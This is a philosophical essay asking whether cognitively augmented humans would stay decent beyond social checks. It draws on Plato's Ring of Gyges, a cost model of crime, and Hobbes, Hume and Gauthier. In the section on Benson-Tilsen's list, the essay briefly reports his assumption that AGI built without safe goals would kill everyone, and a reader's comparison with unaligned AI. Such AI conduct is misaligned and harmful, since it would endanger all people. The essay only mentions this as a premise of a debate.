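# The Ring of Gyges and augmented humans: would people stay decent beyond the reach of social checks?

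## The Ring of Gyges and its application to augmented humans

The Ring of Gyges, in Book II of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from about 375 BC, is a magic ring that makes its wearer invisible. Glaucon, Plato's brother and one of the speakers, tells the story to press Socrates on whether anyone would act justly if wrongdoing carried no risk. The same question arises about augmented humans, people whose cognitive ability has been raised far above the present human range by genetic, neural or computational means. Such people might one day have unaccountable capability, which is ability so great that others can no longer catch them, punish them or refuse them cooperation they need.

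### Glaucon's story and the two lives

In Glaucon's telling, an ancestor of Gyges was a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, though tradition has given the ring to Gyges himself. After heavy rain and an earthquake, the ground opened where the shepherd was grazing his flock. He climbed down and found a hollow bronze horse, and inside it a larger-than-human corpse with a gold ring on its hand. He took the ring. At the shepherds' monthly meeting he happened to turn its setting towards his palm, and the men beside him began talking as if he had left. He experimented until he was sure the ring made him invisible, then arranged to be sent as one of the messengers to the king. At the palace he seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

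Glaucon next imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man. He suggests that nobody is strong-willed enough to leave other people's goods alone when he could take what he liked from the market, enter any house, sleep with anyone, and kill or free whomever he chose. The two men would behave alike, and Glaucon offers this as strong evidence that people are just only under constraint. He adds that onlookers would privately think a ring-wearer who stole nothing a great fool, and would praise him to one another only because each of them fears becoming a victim.

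Glaucon then sets the ring aside and compares two whole lives. Like a first-rate pilot or physician, his perfectly unjust man knows what he can and cannot attempt and corrects his mistakes. He talks his way out of accusations, and when persuasion fails he has friends, money and force. He commits the greatest wrongs but has the best reputation, which brings him office, a good marriage, victory in lawsuits and wealth. The perfectly just man does no wrong but has a reputation for the worst injustice. He stays just through whipping, the rack and blinding, and is finally crucified.

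Everyone in the dialogue already grants that a reputation for justice brings rewards, as McAleer (2020) explains in *Plato's Republic*. Glaucon therefore swaps the reputations of the just and unjust man, because otherwise no one could tell whether the just man values justice or the rewards of seeming just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus want proof that the scorned just person still lives better than the honoured unjust one. Socrates will answer that justice is the good order of a person's own soul.

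The unjust man in this second portrait is closer to the augmented human than the shepherd is, because he gets away with injustice through his own skill, whereas the shepherd has an ordinary mind and relies on a remarkable device. Adeimantus directly links ability to injustice when he asks why anyone with superior "resources of mind, money, body, or family" would honour justice and not laugh at it. He makes an exception for the few people of godlike character whom injustice disgusts.

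### Three separate claims

Glaucon begins by announcing three claims. He takes them from Thrasymachus, an earlier speaker who had praised injustice, and insists that he does not believe them himself.

The claim about origins is that justice began as a bargain. On this account, doing wrong benefits the person who does it, but suffering wrong harms a person more than doing it benefits them. People who have experienced both, and who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it, agree to give up both and call the terms of their agreement "just". Anyone able to do wrong safely would be mad to join. McAleer points out that this is close to the view of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who derived civil society from a similar exchange of freedom for security.

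Glaucon uses the ring story to argue that people practise justice unwillingly, because they cannot get away with injustice. His remaining claim is that the unjust life is better than the just one for a person who can escape the consequences.

Each of these claims requires different evidence. Whether rules of justice grew out of a pact among the weak is a historical question, and studies of small societies can provide evidence for or against it. What people do when they believe they will not be caught is a psychological question that experiments can test. Which life is better depends on what makes a life good. Facts about how wrongdoers fare are somewhat relevant to that question, but the number of people who do wrong cannot settle it.

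One of these claims can also be true while another is false. A rule that started as a truce among frightened people may, some generations later, have followers who care about it for its own sake, a process called internalisation. Injustice might bring great benefits while most people still want no part of it, or people might long to do wrong and be mistaken about how much good it would do them. Finding the bargain story plausible is therefore no basis for predicting what the next person to find a ring would do.

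Whether augmented humans would stay decent depends mostly on whether Glaucon's claim about motives is true, and he gives little support for it. He describes what one shepherd did and then reports what everybody would expect of a second man. McAleer doubts that thought experiments can establish basic claims about human nature, and suggests that we should perhaps rely on evolutionary biology and psychology here instead. Glaucon's contemporaries found the outcome obvious, but that may reflect their culture more than human nature in general.

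### Kinds of augmentation and their state in late 2026

Companies already sell embryo selection. Couples going through in vitro fertilisation usually have several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants into a "polygenic score", and rank the embryos by it. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits that include intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents "have your best baby"*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and notes doubts about the figure's accuracy and clinical use. If that is the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring embryos, the highest is projected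 to be only about seven points above the average. The geneticist Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree about it.

Embryo editing is at an earlier stage and currently has a different aim. For *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, Stein (2026) visited Origin Genomics in New York, which is using cells to test a technique for repairing genes that cause disease. Intelligence would be much harder to edit because it depends on a great many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

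Brain implants have mainly had medical uses. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, describe interfaces that let paralysed people control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought. They find little detail behind Elon Musk's ambition to reach superhuman intelligence this way. One obstacle is the number of connections. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification and argues for it, estimated in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that implants of the time supplied fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded.

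Close coupling with AI is the most advanced form of human augmentation, if it counts as augmentation. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from tool use. A calculator, for example, gives the right answer without improving anyone's arithmetic. This distinction matters less for accountability than one might expect, because a person whose AI plans and persuades on her behalf may escape social checks as surely as someone who does so with her own enhanced brain. But the AI user's supplier can cut off her access, and her rivals can often buy the same system.

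None of this yet produces an augmented human in the strict sense, and even what advocates call strong amplification may not. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) Benson-Tilsen asks readers to picture a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Fifty points would take an average person to 150, a score that the bell curve assigns to about one person in 2,300, or more than three million people alive today. The true number is probably lower, since the norms come from rich countries, but courts, employers and neighbours already deal with such people. The same gain would take someone from 150 to 200, a score the curve predicts nobody would reach in a population of eight billion. Benson-Tilsen's stated goal in 2024 was seven standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in a trillion.

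His estimate of a 50-point gain starts from a polygenic score that explains one ninth of the variation in IQ, and so has a correlation of one third with IQ (the square root of one ninth). A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should then yield 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, standard deviations of IQ, which is 50 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains only about 1.5 standard deviations of the spread among siblings, so the plan needs laboratory methods that build up favourable variants over many rounds. In 2024 nobody knew how to give the resulting cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires. The calculation also assumes that a relationship measured among ordinary people holds for genomes far beyond any that have ever existed, which may well be false.

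Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field, whatever it is made of. IQ has no clear meaning for such a mind, because it ranks people against other people. If a human ever became superintelligent, the most likely route would be computational, perhaps a running simulation of a scanned brain, which would not have to fit inside a skull. Benson-Tilsen thinks this route is much more likely than the others to produce a human-like mind with distorted values.

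### The argument

External restraint is what holds a person back because of how she expects others to react. Inner restraint, such as guilt, habit or concern for the people she would hurt, holds her back even when she expects no reaction. In these terms, Glaucon's worry, applied to augmented humans, is an argument with three premises.

- Premise 1: Most people's decency rests largely on external restraint.
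- Premise 2: Great enough augmentation removes external restraint.
- Premise 3: Augmentation does not by itself strengthen inner restraint.
- Conclusion: Others could not count on augmented people to stay decent.

The conclusion is more modest than Glaucon's. He held that every ring-wearer would turn to crime, but the argument about augmented humans requires only that some would and that nobody could tell in advance which ones.

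The word "rests" in Premise 1 is ambiguous. It may mean that fear of others keeps people decent from day to day, so decency should fade soon after the fear does. Or it may mean that other people's reactions formed this decency in childhood, so the habit could outlast its cause. The shepherd found the ring as an adult, after growing up among people who could see him. Someone who received an implant at forty would also have grown up under ordinary social checks. A child born from a selected embryo would be unusual from the start and might outwit the adults trying to raise her.

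In *The Significance of Politics*, Irani contrasts Glaucon, who traces injustice to an inborn desire to have more than others, with his brother Adeimantus, who traces it to what parents, poets and priests teach. These teachers recommend justice for the reputation and rewards it brings, so a quick-witted listener concludes that seeming just is enough. If Adeimantus is right, a different education could strengthen people's inner restraint.

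Benson-Tilsen gives reasons for Premise 2, although he favours amplification and warns that he does not accept every item on his list of dangers as written. Very intelligent people would be unlike the people society has learned to deal with. Others would be worse at instilling values in them, understanding what they were doing, noticing when they lied and carrying out punishments. They could escape social checks through concealment (others cannot tell who did it), impunity (others cannot punish it) or independence (others have nothing to withhold). The premise is easy to grant for a superhuman mind but hard to grant for one person with an extra 50 IQ points, because many people with that score already live under ordinary law.

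Whether augmented people could escape social checks also depends on who else has the technology. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that a minority with sole access might escape regulation by everyone else, while wide access would also make the majority better at regulating. Access is already uneven. In *Optimized Offspring* (2026), D'Agostino reports that some families are buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot.

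As for Premise 3, the amplification Benson-Tilsen discusses by definition excludes kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation, and in practice would target whatever IQ tests measure. He compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. But he argues elsewhere that judgement and wisdom are hard cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding, so more brainpower should improve them too. His argument is somewhat persuasive for harms people do through ignorance or short-sightedness, but much less so for the kind of wrong in Glaucon's story, because a man can understand exactly what he is taking from someone else and still want it.

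## Concealment, impunity and independence: three ways to escape accountability

Premise 2 is that great enough augmentation removes external restraint. This covers three kinds of escape, each of which can occur without the others. With concealment, other people cannot tell who did something, or that anyone did it. With impunity, they know who did it but cannot punish that person. With independence, the person needs nothing that others could withhold.

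### An invisible thief, a diplomat and a hermit

A thief who can turn invisible has only concealment. If a shopkeeper happens to grab his wrist, a court can jail him and his friends can drop him, like any other thief. A diplomat who injures someone while driving drunk may have no concealment, because the police know her name and the newspapers print it. Her immunity gives her impunity in the host country's courts, but the government can still send her home and people can shun her. A hermit who grows his own food and wants no company has independence, so he loses nothing when the village shuns him. But if he burns down a barn, the villagers can work out who did it and a judge can send him to prison.

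A person too strong to arrest may still have a lot to lose if others stop cooperating with her, so impunity doesn't guarantee independence. Punishing her requires getting hold of her or her property, but others can withhold cooperation just by refusing to trade with her, work for her or keep her company. Impunity and independence are easy to confuse because shunning feels like a punishment. The distinction blurs if she can force others to work for her, since the same force then protects her from punishment and gets her much of what they would have withheld.

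In *The Republic*, the ring at first gives the shepherd only concealment. The king's guards could have executed him if they had caught him while he was visible. The throne adds impunity, because the guards now obey him and it matters much less who learns how he became king. He still needs guards, so he is not independent.

Adeimantus comes close to drawing the same distinction. He imagines a clever young man who plans to join secret clubs for concealment and to learn rhetoric, so that with persuasion and some force he can keep his unlawful gains. Adeimantus then raises the objection that the gods "cannot be deceived, neither can they be compelled", which rules out concealment and impunity in turn. The young man replies that the gods may not exist or may not care, and that if they do, the poets teach that they can be won over with sacrifices, which he can pay for out of what he stole. Neither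 brother considers independence. Their unjust man wants public office, a good marriage and business partners, and he can get these only from other people.

### When a wrong act pays

A simple model from the economics of crime helps compare the three escapes. In his *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Gary Becker (1993) traced his interest in crime to a day in the 1960s when he was late to examine a student at Columbia University. He compared the price of parking in a lot with the size of a fine and his chance of getting one, parked illegally, and got no ticket.

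Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) turned this into a general theory, in which a person commits an offence if she expects more from it than from any other use of her time and resources. Suppose the offence brings her Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing s. (Becker uses f for the punishment, but f has another meaning below.) The offence is then worth p × U(Y − s) + (1 − p) × U(Y) to her, where U measures how much she values a given amount. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to Y − ps.

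Becker put most other influences, including a person's willingness to break the law, into one catch-all variable. Grasmick and Bursik (1990), in *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, separated out two of them: the respect an offender would lose among people who matter to her, and the shame she would feel if she offended her own conscience. With both included, and with lost respect broadened to lost cooperation of every kind, a wrong act pays when

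b > p(s + f) + g

Here b is what the person gains from the act compared with her best lawful alternative, p is the chance that others find out she did it, s is the punishment, f is the future cooperation she would lose, and g is the guilt or other inner distress she would feel. The chance of discovery does not multiply g, because she knows what she did whether or not anyone else does.

Grasmick and Bursik tested their version in 1985 by interviewing 360 randomly chosen adults in an American city about tax cheating, petty theft and drunk driving. People who saw a greater threat of legal punishment, or of shame, were less inclined to commit each offence. The results for lost respect fitted the theory less well, so the survey supports s and g better than f. The survey measured what people said they would do, and some may have been wrong or untruthful.

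Becker's p is the chance of conviction, which is close to zero for both the invisible thief and the diplomat, though for different reasons. Defining p instead as the chance of discovery distinguishes the two cases, because the thief then has a low p, while the diplomat has a high p and an s near zero. The hermit has an f near zero.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures on an arbitrary scale, that b = 100, p = 0.5, s = 120, f = 60 and g = 30. The expected loss from the act is 0.5 × (120 + 60) + 30 = 120, more than the gain of 100, so the person refrains. The table shows the result of each escape alone and of two combined.

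| Escape | Change | Cost from other people, p(s + f) | Total cost with g = 30 | g at which the act stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 90 | 120 | 10 |
| Concealment | p falls to 0.05 | 9 | 39 | 91 |
| Impunity | s falls to 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Independence | f falls to 0 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Impunity and independence | s and f fall to 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Any one escape is enough to make the act worthwhile. To stay honest, the person would need about three times her present inner cost with concealment, but only a third more than at present with independence. A partial escape can also be enough, since the act becomes worthwhile once p drops below about 0.39, s below 80 or f below 20.

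Concealment has the largest effect of the three single escapes because p multiplies both s and f. The order of the other two depends on the sizes of s and f. In a village with no police, where people mostly deal with offenders by shunning them, s might be 20 and f 160. Impunity would then lower the total cost only from 120 to 110, and the person would still refrain, whereas independence would lower it to 40.

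The same multiplication may help explain an old finding about deterrence. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of punishment. In Becker's version, certainty has the greater effect only if offenders enjoy risk, but this condition is unnecessary once f is included. In the example, raising p by a tenth adds 9 to the expected cost, while raising s by a tenth adds only 6, because raising p also makes the offender more likely to lose her friends and customers.

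Society could try to make up for a low p with harsher punishment. With p at 0.05, s would have to rise from 120 to 1,340 to bring the total cost back to 100. Becker mentions that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. But harsher punishment won't deter someone whom nobody can punish or, as Grasmick and Bursik note, someone who sees no chance of getting caught.

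Concealment also becomes less reliable with repetition. If each act has an independent 5% chance of discovery, someone who commits twenty has a 64% chance of at least one being discovered.

So far b has stayed fixed, but augmentation could change it in either direction. A more capable person can attempt bigger crimes, and a gain of 1,000 would far exceed every cost in the table. She can also earn more from honest work, which makes crime less attractive. Becker notes that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. A moderately augmented person whom the police can still catch may therefore have more reason to obey the law than unaugmented people do.

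### Benson-Tilsen's list

Benson-Tilsen gives seven reasons why society might be worse at regulating very intelligent people, under the heading "Intrinsic regulatory escape" in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The wrong he has in mind is research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the full range of human mental abilities. He assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless its builders had first worked out how to give it safe goals. Only one of the reasons is specific to AGI, and the others apply to wrongdoing in general. He does not use the cost model, so the way his reasons are matched to its terms below is an interpretation.

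| What society might do less well | Term affected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Notice their lies, mistakes and overconfidence | p | A successful lie hides the act or the person responsible |
| Understand what they are doing | p | People cannot object to a wrong they do not recognise |
| Carry out punishments | s | The expected penalty falls |
| Offer them empathy, peers and suitable roles | f and g | A person without friends or a place in society has less to lose and fewer people to care about |
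| Instil values and ethics | g | Guilt depends on having accepted the rule |
| Convince them that AGI is dangerous | g | People feel little guilt about an act they think is harmless |
| Be a society they consider sane and good | f and g | People who despise a society care less about its rules and its goodwill |

Four of the seven items affect g, and only three weaken detection or punishment. Much of Benson-Tilsen's worry is therefore whether very intelligent people would develop inner restraint at all. Independence hardly appears. Two items suggest that such people might care less about what society offers them, but none suggests that they could feed, house and defend themselves without it.

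Benson-Tilsen offers these reasons as possibilities and cites no studies of how well parents, courts or employers cope with exceptionally intelligent people today. He assumes open access to the technology, which should raise p again, but only after some time. The method he favours works only on future children, and he expects most people already alive to get little amplification, so the first amplified generation would grow up under unamplified parents, teachers and police.

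In a separate entry in the same essay, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the contest between researchers and regulators could have a soft threshold, beyond which the researchers overwhelm the regulators' ability to stop them. He compares this to tax evasion and media piracy. The worked example also has a threshold. The decision stays the same as p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then changes with a small further drop. Real people differ in g and would change their decisions at different values of p, so wrongdoing would probably rise more gradually.

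The list has not changed Benson-Tilsen's overall support for amplification. In *New cause area*, from March 2026, he writes that it is probably quite helpful against the danger from AGI, though he is not sure. One reader replied that people should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as much as unaligned AI, and perhaps more, because emotion and tribal loyalty drive humans. Benson-Tilsen is also one of several people recommending grants for the field in a round worth $2–4 million, according to *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026). There he lists how to prevent misuse as an open question, and suspects that such social questions are hard to study productively until the technology is much closer.

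### Misjudged risks and changing guilt

People act on their perceived chance of getting caught, which may be far from the true one. *Arrested Development* explains that theories of deterrence assume perceived risk rises and falls with actual risk, but people may partly judge the risk by intuition and rules of thumb. Some of them probably behave well because they overestimate their chance of getting caught. An augmented person who estimated the risk correctly would lose that restraint. One who overestimated her ability to avoid detection would offend and get caught more often.

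Perceived risk also explains rather little of what people do. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) concludes that deterrence reduces crime, but that studies typically find weak effects. It cites a 1993 study of drug laws by MacCoun, in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variance. This is some evidence against Premise 1, since it suggests that something other than fear of punishment keeps most people from offending. But these studies compare people who all face some risk, so they cannot show how the same people would behave if the risk and every social consequence disappeared.

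Becker never thought that fear alone keeps people from crime. In his Nobel lecture he said that moral considerations stop many people from committing crimes even when the crimes would pay and there is no danger of detection. He added that if everyone were always like this, police and jails would be unnecessary. The size of g in practice has to be measured in experiments on people whom nobody can identify.

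The term g may also depend on the others. Tibbetts (1997), in *Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions*, asked university students about imagined situations and distinguished the shame they expected if others found out from the shame they expected if nobody did. Shame without exposure reduced their intentions both to shoplift and to drive drunk, while shame from exposure reduced only their intentions to shoplift. The shame that requires exposure belongs inside the brackets with f, so a person who says she would be ashamed to steal may have less inner restraint than she thinks. Suppose that 20 of the 30 units of g in the worked example were dread of exposure. Concealment would then reduce the total cost to 0.05 × 200 + 10 = 20, rather than 39.

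Concealment can also increase guilt. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel, 2025) describes a model by Murat Mungan in which detection partly relieves an offender's guilt. If an offender felt 30 units of guilt after getting away with it but only 10 after being caught, expected guilt would rise from 20 units at p = 0.5 to 29 at p = 0.05. Those 9 extra units would replace only a small part of the 81 units of external penalty that concealment removes.

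In Mungan's model, people feel guilty only about acts that the law forbids. Steven Shavell treats guilt as a response to breaking a moral norm, whatever the law says. A shepherd who had become king could escape guilt in Mungan's model by changing the law, but in Shavell's account he would still feel guilty about breaking a moral norm.

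## Whether there is reason to be just when no one can find out

Guilt restrains only people who feel it. Someone who felt no guilt and could escape every penalty might still ask whether she had any reason not to steal.

The plainest reason not to steal, even when no one can find out, is that it hurts the victim. But Glaucon asked how justice benefits the just person, so he wanted a reason that would also move someone who did not care about the victim. Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, calls the assumption behind this demand rational egoism, the view that a person has reason to do something if and only if it serves her own interests. Anyone who rejects that view can treat the harm to the victim as reason enough. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show that justice also benefits the just person.

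### Plato: justice as order in the soul

Socrates' reply to Glaucon begins with the structure of the soul. In Book IV of the *Republic* he argues that the soul must have parts, because people can want something and resist it at the same time. A thirsty man may hold back from drinking because he judges that it would be bad for him, so reason must be distinct from appetite. Leontius wants to stare at some corpses and is furious with himself for wanting to, so appetite must be distinct from spirit, the part of the soul that cares about honour. A person is just when each part does its own work, with reason in charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* describes justice as a natural balance of the soul's parts and injustice as an imbalance.

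The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

- A just person is someone whose reason, spirit and appetite each do their proper work.
- People who act unjustly have souls in which the parts do not do so.
- No amount of wealth, power or reputation makes up for living with a disordered soul.
- So injustice is a bad bargain, even for someone whom nobody ever catches.

None of these premises is about other people's reactions. In the cost model, Plato would dispute b, the gain from the act, because he thinks the wrongdoer misjudges what she gains.

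In Books VIII and IX, Plato defends the third premise with a portrait of the tyrant, a man ruled by his lawless appetites who can do anything to other people but is the least able of all to do what he wants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the tyrant's appetites have no limit, so some always go unsatisfied, either because they are too difficult to satisfy or because satisfying one rules out another. He therefore feels poor whatever he owns, regrets what he failed to get, and fears that he will fail again.

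Great ability would remove part of this misery. An augmented tyrant could satisfy many desires that a Greek tyrant could not, though she still could not satisfy two that conflict. Plato also describes a different fear in Book IX, where he imagines a god carrying off a rich man and his slaves to a desert with no other free men to help him. He says the master would live in terror of his slaves. This fear depends on the slaves' power to hurt him, so someone with impunity would feel little of it.

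It is also unclear how far the portrait applies to less extreme wrongdoers. Socrates compares the most unjust soul with the most just one, and does not put the just man through the misfortunes Glaucon specified. The Encyclopedia notes that people who mainly want honour or money could escape regret, frustration and fear if they had a suitable education and orderly surroundings. A careful embezzler with modest tastes might therefore escape them too.

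Socrates has two further arguments, both about pleasure, for people who would accept some frustration to get what they want. He claims that the philosopher, who prefers learning, is the best judge of pleasures because she knows something of the pleasures of money and honour, while the money-lover knows very little of the pleasures of learning. He then argues that most bodily pleasures only relieve a painful lack, as eating relieves hunger, and that the philosopher's pleasures are genuine because they do more than relieve a lack. Even if both arguments succeed, they mostly rank activities. They give someone a reason to prefer learning to eating, but a thief can love learning too, and may steal to pay for the time to study.

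In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs accused Plato of a fallacy. Glaucon had asked for a reason to act justly, and Socrates gave him a reason to have a well-ordered soul. If a person can keep her soul in order while robbing and killing, Socrates has not answered the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato has to show that people with ordered souls refrain from wrongs such as theft, and that they also do what justice requires, such as respecting their parents. He does not have to show that everyone who behaves justly has a just soul, since some people do the right thing for bad reasons. Socrates asserts in Book IV that people with ordered souls refrain from such wrongs, but he gives no real argument for it, and he never takes up whether they do what justice requires. The Encyclopedia suggests treating the claim he does make as a bold empirical hypothesis, which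 would take a great many psychologists to test.

Plato's defenders have tried to close the gap in two ways. One appeals to knowledge. In Books V to VII the just person is a philosopher who understands goodness, and Socrates seems to think goodness is a kind of unity or harmony. Someone who understood and loved harmony might want to produce more of it, in other people's lives as well as her own. But Socrates says eight times that philosophers will have to be compelled to rule the ideal city, which is odd if their knowledge already moves them to help others.

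The alternative reply is based on upbringing. In Books II and III the city's guardians learn as children to love what is fine and hate what is shameful, before they can understand why, and Socrates expects the training to last "through everything". If only people raised in this way ever develop ordered souls, then people with ordered souls will behave well. This reply is more believable, but it makes childhood training the cause of good conduct, and the order of the soul might be only another result of that training. It would also offer little reassurance about an augmented person who had been raised badly.

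Plato did not expect intelligence to make up for a bad upbringing. In Book VI Socrates lists the gifts a philosopher needs, including quick learning and a good memory. He warns that people with these gifts often receive a bad education and become, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "outstandingly bad".

Moehler objects in *Contractarianism* that Socrates in an important sense changes the subject, and that his view of morality rests on assumptions about reality and knowledge that are difficult to prove. This criticism seems fair. Plato's answer would work no matter how well a wrongdoer hid, but it depends on his second premise, which he hardly argues for.

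### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes tried to show that there is reason to be just from fewer assumptions. In *Leviathan* (1651) he assumes that people mainly want to stay alive and live comfortably, and that they are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others" (quoted in Moehler). Nobody is safe alone, so it is reasonable for each person to give up the right to do as she likes to others, if they do the same. For Hobbes, justice means keeping covenants, which are agreements that one side carries out later than the other. In an example from Davis, two farmers, Selma and George, agree to help each other with the harvest. Selma's crops ripen first, and after George helps her bring them in, she must decide whether to help him.

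Hobbes's main solution is a state strong enough to punish people who break their word. Davis illustrates how this works with two bakers at a fair who agree on a price for pies. If both keep to it, each earns $500. If one undercuts the other, she earns $800 and her rival $200. If both undercut, each earns $250. Whatever the other does, each baker earns more by undercutting, yet both would be better off if neither did, a pattern known as a prisoner's dilemma. If their trade association imposes a $600 fine for undercutting, an undercutter earns at most $200, and a baker who keeps the agreement earns at least that much. The fine works only if somebody notices the low price and can collect the money.

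Hobbes imagines an objector, the "Foole", who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that agreements are useful but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. His objection concerns cases where the penalty is too small or too unlikely to matter.

Hobbes replies that everyone needs allies to survive, and that allies have reason to accept only people they expect to keep their agreements. Someone who breaks agreements and thinks it reasonable to do so can therefore enter or remain in a society only "by the error of them that receive him". Nobody can count on such errors, so a person who relies on them for her safety acts against reason, even if she is lucky.

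The obvious objection is that some gambles are worth taking. Davis supposes that a baker could make ten million dollars by breaking the agreement, with a 25% chance of ten years in jail. He suggests on Hobbes's behalf that such opportunities are very rare and that people are bad at estimating the risks. Both points are reasonable for ordinary people, but an augmented person might estimate the risks well and might also be able to create such opportunities herself.

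She could also cause others to make the mistakes that Hobbes thought nobody could count on. He says that a man who breaks his covenant "declareth" that he thinks he may with reason do so. But people learn nothing from a breach they never notice, and someone skilled enough at concealment could count on their not noticing. Hobbes's reply also assumes that she depends on allies, so it fails if she doesn't need them.

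### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume took up the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751, available at Hume Texts Online). He argues that nearly every virtue benefits the person who has it. Temperance is an easy case, since heavy drinking would not be a vice if it were as harmless as air or water. Good manners make other people enjoy our company, and kindness is pleasant to feel.

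Justice is the exception, because its benefits come from many people following a general rule. A single just act can do more harm than good, as when someone repays a debt to a person who will misuse the money. A "sensible knave" may therefore think that one dishonest act would make him much richer without doing society much damage. He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, and considers himself wise because he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

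Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one he will accept. If such a man feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we can expect him to act accordingly. Hume's doubt rests on a general view he defends in an appendix, that reason discovers facts and the means to our ends, but only feeling makes us want anything in the first place. If that is right, no argument could give the knave a motive that his feelings don't supply.

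Hume does give everyone else reasons to be just. He thinks honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to make up for it, and cannot be happy without peace of mind and a satisfactory view of their own conduct. They also have the satisfaction of watching knaves who meant to cheat secretly and in moderation meet a temptation they cannot resist, and lose their reputation and everyone's future trust.

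This last argument works only if knaves get caught, which Hume attributes as much to their lack of self-control as to other people's vigilance. An augmented knave might hide better than Hume's and also know when to stop. But Hume also argues that even if knaves were "ever so secret and successful", they would have given up the enjoyment of a good character, "with themselves at least", for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that our natural needs are few and that money cannot buy the best pleasures, including conversation, study, health and, above all, peaceful reflection on one's own conduct.

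Hume makes the comparison easier for himself by assuming that the knave spends his gains on trinkets. Someone might cheat to win a war or pay for research she believed in. A secret knave could also keep his health, his books and his friends. He must lose only one thing on Hume's list, peaceful reflection on his own conduct, and he would miss that only if he minded what he had done. So the argument explains well why honest people have no reason to envy knaves, but it doesn't give a contented knave a reason to change.

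It therefore matters where the dislike of treachery comes from. On Moehler's reading of Hume, people first follow rules of justice because their private interests usually coincide with everyone's interest in a stable society. If the rules last, people come to value them for their own sake, and following them becomes second nature. Someone who had gained little from other people's good conduct since childhood might not come to value the rules in this way.

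### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) wanted an answer to the Foole that relied on neither sympathy nor the police. In *Morals by Agreement* he asks whether it is rational for self-interested people to keep a fair agreement, and he compares two kinds of person. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects to benefit her most. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair arrangements that benefit everyone involved, even when she could gain by cheating. She does so only with people she expects to keep to them too, so she is not easily exploited.

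How well each of them does depends on what other people can see. If everyone's character is fully visible, two constrained bakers will recognise each other, keep to their price and earn $500 each. Nobody will trust a straightforward baker to keep the agreement, so she will earn $250. If nobody can tell the two kinds of baker apart, the straightforward ones do better, because they lose nothing by being willing to cheat. Gauthier thought real people are in between. He called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

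To see how much translucency his argument needs, suppose cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives and exploits a constrained one. (In the cost model, p meant the chance of discovery.) When nobody recognises or deceives anybody, everyone gets 1/3.

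A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 whenever she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits her. On average she gets

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever he meets a constrained one and deceives her, so on average he gets

1/3 + 2rq/3

The first amount is larger than the second when

p/q > (r + 1)/r

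Constraint is then the better policy even for a purely selfish person. If half the population is constrained, r is 0.5 and the threshold on the right is 3. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the ratio on the left is 4, so constraint is better. A constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If the deceivers improve and q rises to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6, below the threshold, and the averages become 0.38 for the constrained maximiser and 0.50 for the straightforward one.

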